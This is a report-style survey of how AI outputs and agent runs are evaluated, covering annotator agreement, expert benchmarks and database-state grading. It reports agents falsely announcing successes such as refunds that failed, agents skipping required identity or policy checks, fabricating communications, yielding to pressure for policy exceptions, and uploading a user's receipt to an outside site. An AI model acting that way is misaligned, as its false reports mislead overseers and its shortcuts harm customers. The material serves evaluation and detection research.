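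Reviewers then saw the source and decided whether it supported all the information in the answer. A page that gives Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the album's release date as November 1968 supports the claim that he was 25, even though reviewers have to calculate his age. A single unsupported detail made the whole answer fail. Using one label for the whole answer keeps the form short but doesn't show which detail was unsupported, so reviewers should check a long answer one claim at a time.

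The test deliberately does not check whether the source is right, so a chatbot that accurately repeats an airline's outdated policy page will pass.

Nine trained, full-time annotators rated the answers, with five rating each one. On the question about the source, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was between 0.69 and 0.79, depending on the kind of text. Agreement with two of the paper's authors, who acted as experts, was lower, at 0.61 for news summaries and 0.54 for answers in one set of conversations. Most of the disagreements in the conversations were about names. For example, when an answer mentioned John Mayer but the document had only "mayer", the annotators accepted it and the experts did not.

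The question about clarity gave worse results. On news summaries, alpha was 0.46 among the annotators and −0.04 between them and the experts, because the annotators accepted vague summaries that the experts rejected. The annotators seem to have been lenient in the same way, which couldn't be seen from their agreement with each other alone.

Reviewers found that the source article fully supported only 54% of the clear summaries that journalists wrote, compared with 87% to 99% of those from three summarising programs. Human-written text is therefore a risky standard for judging whether a source supports a summary.

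Reviewers can agree much less about some kinds of error than about whether there is an error at all. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) reports an alpha of 0.53 for whether a summary contained any factual error, 0.56 for errors that add something the source doesn't contain, and 0.19 for errors that distort what it does contain. A team could still use those reviewers' judgments of whether a summary contains an error, but it shouldn't rely on their counts of distortions.

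### Choices, scales and flags

Training a chat model takes many labels, so developers have mostly used quicker templates. Reviewers may pick the better of two responses, rate a response on a scale, or answer yes-or-no questions, often called flags, about specific faults.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI had people judge responses for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered 11 yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made things up, failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. They then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Ranking is efficient because ordering nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons, but all 36 depend on one person's reading of one prompt.

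OpenAI dropped one early flag, "potentially harmful", because reviewers had to speculate about how someone would use the text. Reviewers instead answered narrower questions, such as whether the response contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. This is a good model for flags in general because reviewers can answer such questions from the text alone.

More importantly, the instructions also changed which criteria came first. Contractors put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The exception was when one response was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine or law. The same pair of responses could therefore get opposite labels at different stages. For example, if a refund fails and an airline's agent reports the failure in one response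 but claims in another that the refund was processed, a reviewer who puts helpfulness first may well choose the false claim. Putting truthfulness first helps only if the reviewer can find out whether the refund went through.

Anthropic took a looser approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowd workers chatted with a model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two. They also recorded how strong each preference was, and the researchers discarded the weakest.

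Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies with broken web links. It kept workers based on how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, without checking whether their judgments agreed with anyone else's.

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken OpenAI's screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. At Anthropic, crowd workers and researchers agreed about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor. Corrected for chance and ignoring ties, 72.6% becomes about 0.45 and 63% becomes about 0.26.

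The comparison isn't quite fair to Anthropic's workers. InstructGPT's figures are for people who followed the same instructions, while Anthropic compared workers who used their own judgment with researchers who had their own views. Some pairs are also hard to choose between. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), even the researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

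### How confident wording hides errors

A single preference or score doesn't show why the reviewer gave it. To study this, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had two groups of crowd workers judge the same 900 texts, most of them written by language models. One group rated each text from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they liked. The other group answered ten yes-or-no questions about errors in each text, including factual mistakes, repetition, irrelevance and refusal to answer a reasonable request.

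The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request had much less effect, so a response could get a good score despite being wrong.

Flags can also be unreliable. As a check, the researchers sometimes showed workers responses that a model had written for different prompts. These responses were irrelevant but no less factual, and the instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. The workers still marked them as less factual, probably because they had decided the responses were bad and then found faults to match.

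The order of the questions matters for a similar reason. The workers who looked for errors also gave an overall score at the end, and their scores tracked the listed errors more closely than the other group's did. A team that wants an unprompted opinion can ask for the overall score before asking about errors, or ask different people.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models a hidden instruction to write cautiously, assertively, in simple language or in complex language, and compared the results with ordinary responses. Crowd workers flagged errors in 1,500 responses. Because the instructions might have changed the actual number of errors, the researchers carefully checked 300 responses for each kind of error themselves. The table gives the share of responses with a factual error, excluding refusals.

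| Style | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers' order is the reverse of the researchers'. The crowd's error rate was more than half the researchers' for cautious responses, but about a tenth for assertive ones. The cautious responses probably contained fewer errors, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

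The researchers' figures have weaknesses. The researchers knew what they were testing, and if they spread their 300 checks evenly over the five styles, each percentage comes from about 60 responses. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could then be only about seven responses. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is unlikely to be due to chance.

Pay and time may explain some of the missed errors. Workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for checking two responses for every kind of error, which is less than three minutes' work at the study's median rate of just over £13 an hour. Someone in that much of a hurry is likely to look up only what sounds doubtful, and assertive responses rarely sound doubtful.

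This problem was hard to see from the workers' agreement scores. In the first experiment, Gwet's AC1 was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals. That statistic stays high when nearly every answer is "no", so workers can reach such figures while missing most of the errors. It would help to include some responses with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

### Experts and finished work

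By 2025, models could write answers that a crowd worker was unlikely to be able to judge, and three prominent tests used experts instead, each with a quite different template.

For OpenAI's HealthBench, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the marking criteria for 5,000 health conversations. A criterion might be that the response tells the user to seek emergency care. Each criterion the response meets adds or subtracts points. A model checks each new response against the criteria, so no physician has to read it. OpenAI found that the model's judgments matched physicians' judgments about as often as physicians' judgments matched each other.

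The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (August 2025) reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year. But their worst-case performance was about a third lower, and they were still unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask the user for more information. An average over thousands of conversations can easily hide these weaknesses.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had experts compare whole pieces of work, such as spreadsheets, legal documents and slides, for tasks from 44 occupations. A reviewer from the same occupation saw the request and unlabelled work by a model and a human professional, ranked the pieces, and wrote a justification. Each review took over an hour on average. The blinding wasn't perfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

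At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. The experts' agreement was 70.8%, with half credit when one expert chose a tie and the other chose a winner. With half credit, experts who picked at random would score 50% if they never chose ties, and 56% if they chose wins, losses and ties equally often. Patwardhan and colleagues thought the standard agreement statistics were less suitable because the grades were ordered, but weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can both handle ordered grades.

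They also asked other experts to look again at work by GPT-5 that had lost. In about 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's version was better. The most common verdict was that the work was usable but not as good as the human's. In about 3% of ratings, experts rated it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Unlike a win rate, this second template distinguishes a narrow loss from a serious failure, such as recommending fraud.

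Expert time is expensive, so others have replaced the experts with models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reused GDPval's design with model judges, and one judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 87%.

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, including animations, floor plans and games, most of which freelancers had already been paid to do. They first tried detailed criteria for each project and found that work could meet the criteria and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design. This is an argument against rubrics, though it applies less to HealthBench, where physicians can often name in advance what a safe answer must include.

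Evaluators instead compared the AI's work with the freelancer's, chose one of three grades and wrote a justification. The lowest grade was for work that a reasonable client would not accept, the middle one for work that met the brief as well as the freelancer's, and the highest for work that was also better overall. Three people judged each project, and the majority decided. In a later count based on the justifications, about 46% of the AI deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files, with some having more than one of these problems.

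Mazeika and colleagues reported 94.4% agreement on whether the AI had succeeded, and called this high reliability. But the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, so nearly every answer was "no". Two evaluators who each rejected 97% of the work at random would agree 94.2% of the time. The six agents' published success rates average 1.75%. If the 94.4% refers to pairs of evaluators, a rough calculation from that average gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.35 or lower. The agreement figure therefore adds little support to the headline result, which is still believable because the researchers separately audited every deliverable that evaluators had marked as a success.

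Evaluators also compared pairs of AI deliverables. They agreed exactly 56.9% of the time and made opposite choices only 5.9% of the time. If both figures refer to pairs of votes, GDPval's half credit for ties would raise the 56.9% to about 75%, so comparing the published figure directly with GDPval's 70.8% would wrongly suggest that these evaluators agreed less.

The 94.4% also can't be used to estimate agreement on a more capable agent's work. If an agent succeeded on 40% of projects, chance agreement would be only about 52%, and the evaluators' agreement would be much more informative. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. Their evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes judging work that had typically taken a freelancer more than 11 hours.

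### Whether disagreement is a mistake

Most of these projects treated disagreement as a problem to reduce. Mazeika and colleagues told evaluators to imagine a reasonable client so that personal taste would matter less, and OpenAI rewrote instructions that were confusing or inconsistent. Some evidence supports this view. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, while the majority choice of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. This suggests that disagreement wasn't purely a matter of taste, unless the researchers happened to share the most common taste.

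In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty listed seven "myths" about human labelling, including the beliefs that disagreement is bad and that more detailed guidelines will fix it. They argued that people may disagree because a sentence is vague or the categories don't fit it, as well as because someone was careless, and that forcing them to agree discards evidence of the cause. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank similarly argued that several labels can be reasonable for the same item, and urged researchers to publish every individual label instead of only the majority label.

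Paul Röttger and colleagues argued in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2022) that the choice between prescriptive and descriptive labelling depends on what the labels are for. Prescriptive labelling suits a company that wants to enforce a policy. Everyone applies one written view, so disagreement means that the rules are unclear or someone has misapplied them. In descriptive labelling, reviewers give their own opinions and disagreement is part of the result, which suits a researcher who wants to know how different people see a text.

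In one study, three groups labeled the same social media posts as hateful or not. One group gave personal opinions, another used a one-sentence definition, and the third used full guidelines. Agreement was much higher with the full guidelines, but the short definition produced no more agreement than asking for opinions. A team that defines "helpful" in one sentence is therefore probably still collecting opinions.

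One template can need both kinds of question. Suppose reviewers are checking a message from an airline's agent. They can use written rules to judge whether the agent claimed that a refund had gone through, and a reviewer who gets this wrong has made a mistake. How sympathetic the message sounded is a matter of opinion, and the airline would want to know if two customers in five found it cold. The team should decide which kind each question is before labelling starts. Anthropic's 63% is hard to interpret partly because the workers gave their own opinions, but the researchers then compared those answers with the researchers' own opinions as if there were a right answer.

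Even when a question has a right answer, the options can be too close to choose between. Rashkin and colleagues let their experts mark such cases as "either option acceptable", so that a reasonable difference doesn't count as an error. But neither using the majority label nor keeping the full spread of labels corrects mistakes that reviewers share. If nearly everyone misses the factual errors in assertive responses, those errors will be missing from both.

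### Criteria that change during review

Prescriptive labelling depends on someone writing the rules in advance, which can be hard. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use a tool for writing criteria and grading model outputs. The participants needed criteria to grade, but grading also showed them what their criteria should be. They added and reworded criteria as they read, and some went back and changed earlier grades. The researchers called this "criteria drift".

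Suppose a reviewer starts by grading an airline's refund messages on whether they explain the outcome clearly. After 30 messages, she notices that agents keep promising a payment date that isn't in the airline's policy. She adds a criterion for this and applies it from message 31. The first 30 messages now look better than the rest only because she didn't grade them on the new criterion.

A team that freezes its template before reading any outputs will miss faults it didn't foresee. If it never freezes the template, reviewers will judge early and late outputs by different criteria, so nobody can tell whether a later model has improved or the reviewers have become stricter. The team also can't properly test agreement between reviewers, because that requires complete written instructions.

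A sensible compromise is to let the criteria change during a pilot and then freeze them. Freitag and colleagues added their category for garbled segments after a pilot. Rashkin and colleagues ran pilots of 50 to 100 items in which annotators had to justify every answer, and used the justifications to find common mistakes and revise the instructions. Annotators stopped writing justifications once the main work began because they were slow to write. The average time per conversation fell from about 375 seconds in the pilot to 137 at the start of the main work and 73 by the end.

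Labels from the pilot shouldn't count towards the final results unless reviewers redo them under the frozen template. Each label should also carry the template's version number, because the template will eventually change. People think of some criteria only when they see a particular output, and a new model may fail in ways that no earlier model did. When the team changes the template, reviewers can label one sample of outputs under both versions. The difference between the two sets of labels is a rough measure of how much of any change in the scores comes from the template.

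## Checking the system state after a run

Reviewers using the templates above judge something they can read or open, but an agent that changes a booking also leaves records in other software, and its message doesn't show whether those records are right. Many early tests of tool use checked only whether a model had chosen a suitable function and filled in valid inputs, so they couldn't catch a valid refund request that paid the wrong customer.

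Two tests from 2024, τ-bench and AppWorld, checked the records themselves. τ-bench used a mock airline and shop. In AppWorld, Harsh Trivedi and colleagues gave coding agents personal errands in simulated email, calendar, payment, music and shopping apps.

### Comparing the final database with the expected one

Each τ-bench task comes with a list of the actions a correct agent would take. τ-bench runs those actions to produce the expected database, then compares it with the database the agent left behind. The table makes this comparison for the invented refund run and for two other runs that go wrong in different ways.

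| Record | Before | Expected | Refund fails | Agent sends refund twice | Agent cancels too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The booking | Confirmed | Cancelled | Cancelled | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| Refunds for it | None | One of $240 | None | Two of $240 | One of $240 |
| Customer's other booking | Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed | Cancelled |
| Result | | | Fail | Fail | Fail |

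A reviewer who checked only for a cancelled booking and a $240 refund would wrongly pass the last two runs. The full comparison catches both because it also covers what should have stayed the same.

An agent can easily issue a refund twice if the payment service carries out the first request but its reply gets lost, so the agent tries again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tests agents on this kind of fault. In one task, the agent must send exactly one welcome message, and a retry after a timeout can send two. In another, an invoice record may exist with required fields still empty, so finding the record doesn't show that the agent finished the job.

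Exact comparison works only if the task has one correct final database state. If a customer asks for any morning flight under $300, several final states would be correct. AppWorld instead uses small test programs for each task, which accept different solutions but still detect unwanted changes elsewhere. But someone has to anticipate the unwanted changes or write a general rule against them.

Some tests also give partial credit. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 106 long tasks to do through a browser in real business software, and assigns a weight to each required result. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.9% of the available credit but fully completed only 3.8% of the tasks. Partial credit is useful for measuring progress, but with equal weights, the invented refund run would get half marks for the cancellation while the customer was still owed $240.

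### How often agents announce a success that isn't there

Advani used this kind of grading to count false successes. The main data were 9,876 published runs of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by models from eight families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The simulated customers dealt with an airline, a shop or a phone company.

The final state was right in 8,146 runs. Advani sorted the other 1,730 by searching the agent's closing message for set phrases. "Successfully", "has been" and "all set" counted as claims of success, while "I cannot" and "transferred to a human" counted as admissions of failure. A message with only success phrases was a false success, one with only failure phrases was an honest failure, and one with both or neither was ambiguous.

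| Setting | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Shop | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Phone company | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

In the paper's summary, false successes make up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and shop settings. Across all three settings there were 616 false successes, about 6% of all runs. Their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but its reasoning tended to consist of arguments that an action should have worked, without a check that it had.

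A person then labelled 200 of the failed runs, 100 that the phrase search had called false successes and 100 that it had called honest failures. The person agreed with the search on 91.5%. Advani gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, though the published counts work out at about 0.84. In 11 of the 17 disagreements, the person thought the message was ambiguous. The sample contained none of the 361 runs that the search had called ambiguous, so it doesn't show how many of those were false successes. If all of them were, the overall false success rate would be 56% instead of 36%.

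The labels also don't show that any particular sentence was false. Suppose the agent in the refund example writes, "Your booking has been cancelled. The refund failed with an error, so please contact the refunds desk." The message is true, but the search would label it a false success because the task failed, "has been" counts as a claim of success, and nothing in the message matches the listed admissions of failure. The hand check suggests that such mistakes are fairly uncommon, but catching them requires reading each message claim by claim.

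The phone company's 3% may be low because the simulated customer can also act on the system and check its state, so an agent that wrongly announced a repair might hear straight away that it hadn't worked. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because there was only one such setting and it produced just 15 false successes. The phrase list may also have lowered the figure, since it includes bookings, refunds and returns but could miss a message such as "your data should work now". Even if every ambiguous phone run were a false success, though, the rate would be about 21%, less than half the airline's.

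### The AppWorld figure

Advani's second set of runs doesn't depend on interpreting phrases, because AppWorld agents can finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field. Test programs then check whether the task succeeded. Of 1,879 failed runs with a status, 1,425 (75.8%) had "success" in that field, the highest rate in the study.

The study covered 8,190 runs by four models using four agent designs, but the rate applies to only two of the designs. Advani left out the other two because agents using them never wrote "fail". He also excluded runs that stopped without any status. The two remaining designs had 1,042 such runs, and if those count as failures, false successes make up about 49% of all failures instead of 75.8%.

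The published counts can also be used to calculate how often a report of success was wrong, which may matter more to someone reading a status report. Agents with these two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and about 71% of those reports were wrong. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are all far behind current ones, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often agents do this today. But it is good evidence that false success doesn't depend on how someone interprets a polite closing message.

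False success was also more common on easy tasks, making up 88.2% of failures at the lowest difficulty level and 70.1% at the highest. On the easiest tasks, agents that admitted failure had made 37 calls on average, compared with 23 for agents that wrongly declared success, many of which seem to have stopped too early.

### Finding false successes without the database

A company may not be able to compare every record after every run, so Advani tested two less demanding methods on the τ²-bench logs. The first was to ask a language model whether the agent had completed the task. Five models did this under five sets of instructions. Advani scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model finds a random false success more suspicious than a random real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

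No judge scored above 0.64. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached that figure when Advani hid the closing message, and giving it the full task specification didn't help. The judges also rated honest failures as more likely to have failed than false successes. Confident wording may have misled them, as Advani argues, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appeared when he removed everything the agent had written to the customer.

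The second method was a small program that learned which words and word pairs tend to appear in false successes. Its AUROC was 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training, and it was about 3,300 times faster than a judge. However, when Advani trained such programs on the airline tasks and tested them on the shop tasks, or the reverse, their AUROC was below 0.7.

Advani also compares what share of false successes each method would find if people reviewed the 10% of runs it ranked most suspicious. The program would find 72% and the best judge 13%, but this comparison is unfair to the judge because the two methods ranked different mixes of runs. The paper also reports what share of flagged runs were real false successes, which implies that false successes made up about 7% of the runs the program ranked and about 45% of those the judge ranked. At 45%, even a perfect judge could find only about 22%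 of the false successes in the top 10% of runs.

AUROC doesn't depend on the mix, and the program still scores higher on it. The program could be quite useful for choosing which runs to check. If 70 of 1,000 runs were false successes, a reviewer who opened the 100 runs it rated most suspicious would find about 50 of the 70.

For AppWorld, Advani reports 0.54 for the best judge and 0.95 for the program, but these figures measure something different. The test compared false successes with honest failures, and Advani again asked the judge whether the agent had completed the task. The right answer is "no" for both groups, so a perfect judge couldn't tell them apart and would score 0.5. The program was in effect predicting whether the agent had written "success" or "fail", which the status field already shows.

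There is also a risk of circularity in the τ²-bench result. Advani defined false success by certain phrases and then trained a program on the same messages, so it could have learned the definition instead of the failure. He tried three controls:

- Removing the 30 most influential words and phrases lowered AUROC by only 0.001, from 0.940 to 0.939. But the program used more than 1,800 others, many with similar meanings, and the same tasks could appear in both training and testing.
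- Training on everything except the closing message gave 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone. This is better evidence, because the labels came only from the closing message.
- The AppWorld labels came from a status field and the features from a list of calls, so they shared no wording. This supports the claim that false success is real, but it can't show that the τ²-bench labels are right.

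Another test suggests that the program relies on more than phrases, but the result is not reassuring. Advani turned 50 honest failures into false successes by having a model rewrite their closing messages to confidently claim success. The program rated only 10 of the 50 as more likely than not to be false successes.

### ThinkingBox

*The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) presents ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test of 507 business tasks, as a way to grade agents on the records they leave. The tasks come from a shop, a hotel-booking company, a car insurer, a bank's IT desk and a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. Each model tries every task 20 times.

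Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a customer who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and tells the customer that it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty. To pass, the agent must add the preference to the booking and close the support ticket with the correct resolution.

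The grading program first compares a hash (a short code calculated from the data) of the final database with a hash of the expected one. If any record differs, the hashes will almost certainly differ too. The program then lists the fields that don't match, which the reviewer needs. A language model checks whether the agent warned the customer that the quiet room was subject to availability, because the database doesn't show this.

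Every attempt starts with a fresh copy of the records so that a request left over from one attempt can't make the next one pass. Crashes need separate treatment because a run that stops halfway also leaves the database in the wrong state. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* specifies that infrastructure failures appear separately from agent failures.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the best average, passing 66.5% of its attempts, with GPT-5.4 close behind at 65.4%. A reviewer who checks one run per task would see almost no difference between them. But Opus 5 passed all 20 attempts on 47.5% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 on only 25.3%.

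The study also shows that a successful tool call is weak evidence of a finished task. Li and colleagues gave each failed run one main type of failure. In one type, the agent successfully ran a tool that changes records but left the records in the wrong state, perhaps because it had updated the wrong one. A check that looked only for a successful change would pass these runs. They made up 10.3% of failures on average, ranging from about 2% for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra to 27.8% for o3-pro. Because o3-pro failed about four attempts in five, this was the main failure in roughly 22% of all its attempts, compared with under 1% for the two newer models.

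These figures probably understate the problem. Most failures went into a different category, for runs where the agent didn't recover from a tool error or a failed lookup. Some of those runs may also have contained successful calls that left the wrong records.

ThinkingBox is much weaker evidence of whether agents report truthfully. For 477 of its 507 tasks, the closing message has no effect on the result, so an agent that correctly refunds $240 but tells the customer it refunded $420 would pass. This matters more when developers use the result as a training reward, because on these tasks an agent earns the same reward for a false report as for a true one. Li and colleagues trained one model with this reward and raised its score from 51.7% to 60.8%.

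### When the expected state is wrong

A mismatch can also be the task author's fault. Kirgis and colleagues found 25 faulty τ-bench airline tasks. In nine, the official solution broke the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a basic economy ticket without a valid reason. Another eight had ambiguous instructions. The remaining eight had errors in the data, tools or grading program, such as an upgrade tool that changed a booking's price but not its cabin.

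An agent can fail the first kind of task even when it acts correctly. If the airline's policy rules out refunds on a $240 fare, an agent that refuses one is right, but it scores 0 if the task's author expected a refund. Runs wrongly scored as failures can also make Advani's labels wrong. For example, if Claude Opus 4.5 used its policy loophole and then truthfully said the change "has been" made, the message would look like a false success.

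Removing the faulty tasks, which made up half of the benchmark, nearly doubled average scores, so agents must have got fewer than 2% of those tasks right in all five attempts.

The search probably missed most tasks whose answer keys let bad runs pass. Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that agents almost always failed, and the models that helped with the search looked for failed runs that deserved to pass.

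Experts who check answer keys disagree on some tasks. A team at Amazon had reviewed the same 50 tasks and flagged 24. The two teams gave the same verdict on 41 tasks (kappa 0.64). Two language models found nearly all of the faults that Kirgis and colleagues confirmed, but they also flagged many sound tasks. Models could therefore help list suspect tasks, but a person should read the policy before deciding whether the agent or the answer key is wrong.

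### Right result, wrong route

Sometimes the database ends up in the correct state even though the agent did something it shouldn't have. Advani describes a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which calls this "corrupt success". The study found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench had counted as successes. Agents had skipped required policy checks, made up communications, or followed the wrong procedure and happened to reach the right result. Language models made some of these judgments, so the rates depend on how reliable those judgments were.

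Suppose the airline requires its agent to verify a caller's identity before refunding a fare. The agent skips this step, but the caller is the real customer and the $240 refund is correct, so the database matches the expected state. The airline would still want to know that the agent skipped verification, because the next caller might be someone else with the customer's booking number.

Reviewers have good reason to judge only the outcome. Microsoft gives the example of a test that requires four tool calls in a fixed order. An agent could complete the task but fail this test because it sensibly opened the support ticket first, skipped a lookup it didn't need or retried after a temporary error. Reviewers who mark agents down for taking unfamiliar steps are often measuring only how closely the agent followed the steps the test's author expected.

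Kirgis and colleagues argue against a stronger version of this view, which holds that "a win is a win" because an unexpected shortcut is a sign of ability and separate tests can look for dangerous behaviour. They reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. An agent that got lucky may fail after a small change to the task, and only the log shows that it was lucky. They also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores on the airline tasks, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when simulated customers pressed for exceptions to the policy.

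Some harm doesn't appear in the final state. *SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to convert a personal receipt to a PDF and did so by uploading it to an outside website. The user got the PDF, but a copy of the receipt was left on someone else's server. Chen and colleagues tested automated checkers on agents that operate a computer. The scores below are F1, which combines how many of the real cases a checker finds with how often its findings are right.

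| Checker | Task completion | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Views all screenshots | 56.7 | 69.1 |
| Inspects the computer afterwards (two checkers) | 68.6 and 68.7 | 38.9 and 29.4 |
| Lists the task's risks, then inspects | 74.5 | 75.4 |

All four checkers used the same underlying model, although those that inspected the computer had to work on fresh runs. Inspecting the computer helped them judge whether the agent had finished the task. It helped them notice unsafe behaviour only if they had first worked out what might go wrong, and the same is probably true of people.

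Microsoft accepts that tool calls matter when a task requires or forbids a specific action, and Kirgis and colleagues don't want every agent to follow one script, so the two sides disagree less than it appears. A sensible rule is to accept any route the policy allows and check the steps it requires or forbids. Some of those steps also leave records. For instance, ThinkingBox's tests for the bank's IT desk can check whether an approval exists because the database stores approvals. An airline could likewise store each identity check, so that a missing record would show that the agent had skipped it.

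### Missing, delayed and overwritten records

Benchmark authors control the starting records and can freeze the database when a run ends. Someone reviewing a real airline's agent usually sees the database hours or days later, after other people and programs have used it, so the current record may not accurately show what the agent did.

When a record is missing, the reviewer needs to know whether the system that should hold it is complete, as with the confirmation email. Searching by customer and amount as well as by booking number helps distinguish a refund attached to the wrong booking from no refund, which is a different failure. The reviewer also needs a record of the starting state. A booking that is cancelled now may have been cancelled before the agent touched it, and only a copy from before the run or a dated history would show this.

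When a change takes time to appear, the reviewer may need to check twice. Suppose the airline posts refunds overnight, the agent reports one at 3 p.m., and the reviewer finds nothing at 4 p.m. The reviewer should mark the claim as pending, note when the refund should appear, and check again after that. If the airline has no stated posting time, the team should choose a cutoff before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to wait longer for agents it likes. The agent's wording also matters, because "I have submitted your refund" can be true at 3 p.m. even if the money hasn't reached the customer's account.

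Overwritten records are more dangerous because nothing looks wrong. If the agent's refund fails and a staff member issues the $240 by hand after the customer complains, the database will contain exactly what it should, and a reviewer could easily decide that the agent's report was true. If the agent's refund succeeds and someone later reverses it, the reviewer could wrongly decide that the report was false. A history that records who made each change and when will settle both cases. The best protection is to save a copy of the relevant records as soon as the run ends.

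Screenshots and tool results can fill some of the gaps. Chen and colleagues' checker can use earlier screenshots to find things that have since disappeared, such as a form the agent submitted before moving to another page. However, a screenshot of a submitted form shows only that the agent tried, so the refund may still not have gone through. Reviewers should work from a copy or with read-only access so that they don't change the evidence.

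If no copy or history survives, a matching record isn't enough to confirm the agent's claim. The reviewer can record that the customer has the $240, but can't tell who refunded it.

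## Deriving failure categories from agent runs

Checking the system state shows that a run failed, and often which record is wrong, but not what the developer should change. By 2025, many developers knew their agents' pass rates but not how to raise them. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that passes 14% of the tasks on ITBench, a test of agents that investigate faults in computer systems. The agent might be forgetting what it has read, inventing commands or failing to stop, and each of these needs a different fix. To find out which failures were happening, researchers began to read large numbers of runs and sort the failures they found.

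### From notes to a codebook

Most of these researchers used grounded theory, a method the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss described in 1967. Its central idea is to derive categories from the material, because people who start with a list of categories tend to find what is on it.

To learn how its booking agent fails, an airline could have a reviewer read failed runs without a preset list of failure categories and write down what went wrong in plain words, such as "refund call returned an error, agent said refund was done". The notes have to be specific, because the reviewer can't sort notes that only say "bad answer". After a few dozen runs, the reviewer groups the notes that seem to describe the same failure. The reviewer might group the refund note with "said seat was changed, never called the seat tool", since both customers got a false report. Or the reviewer might keep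 them separate, because the agent tried to make the refund but never tried to change the seat, and the airline would fix those problems differently.

Each group becomes a codebook entry. Two or more reviewers then label a fresh set of runs separately, using only the codebook, and compare their labels. If they keep confusing two categories, they write a rule for telling them apart or merge them. If one category contains quite different failures, they split it. They repeat this with new runs, since they have already discussed the old ones, and stop when the codebook no longer changes.

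Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* with 385 faults that developers had reported and repaired in agent software. Two researchers read the faults in batches of 25 and met after each batch to settle unclear cases and revise their guidelines. They started with narrow technical labels, such as a conflict between software versions, then combined related labels into groups, and finally sorted the groups by the part of the agent they belonged to.

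Written criteria matter a lot, even for a seemingly easier question. When two annotators first decided which software projects counted as agent projects, their Cohen's kappa was only 0.32. It rose to 0.83 after they discussed their disagreements and refined the criteria.

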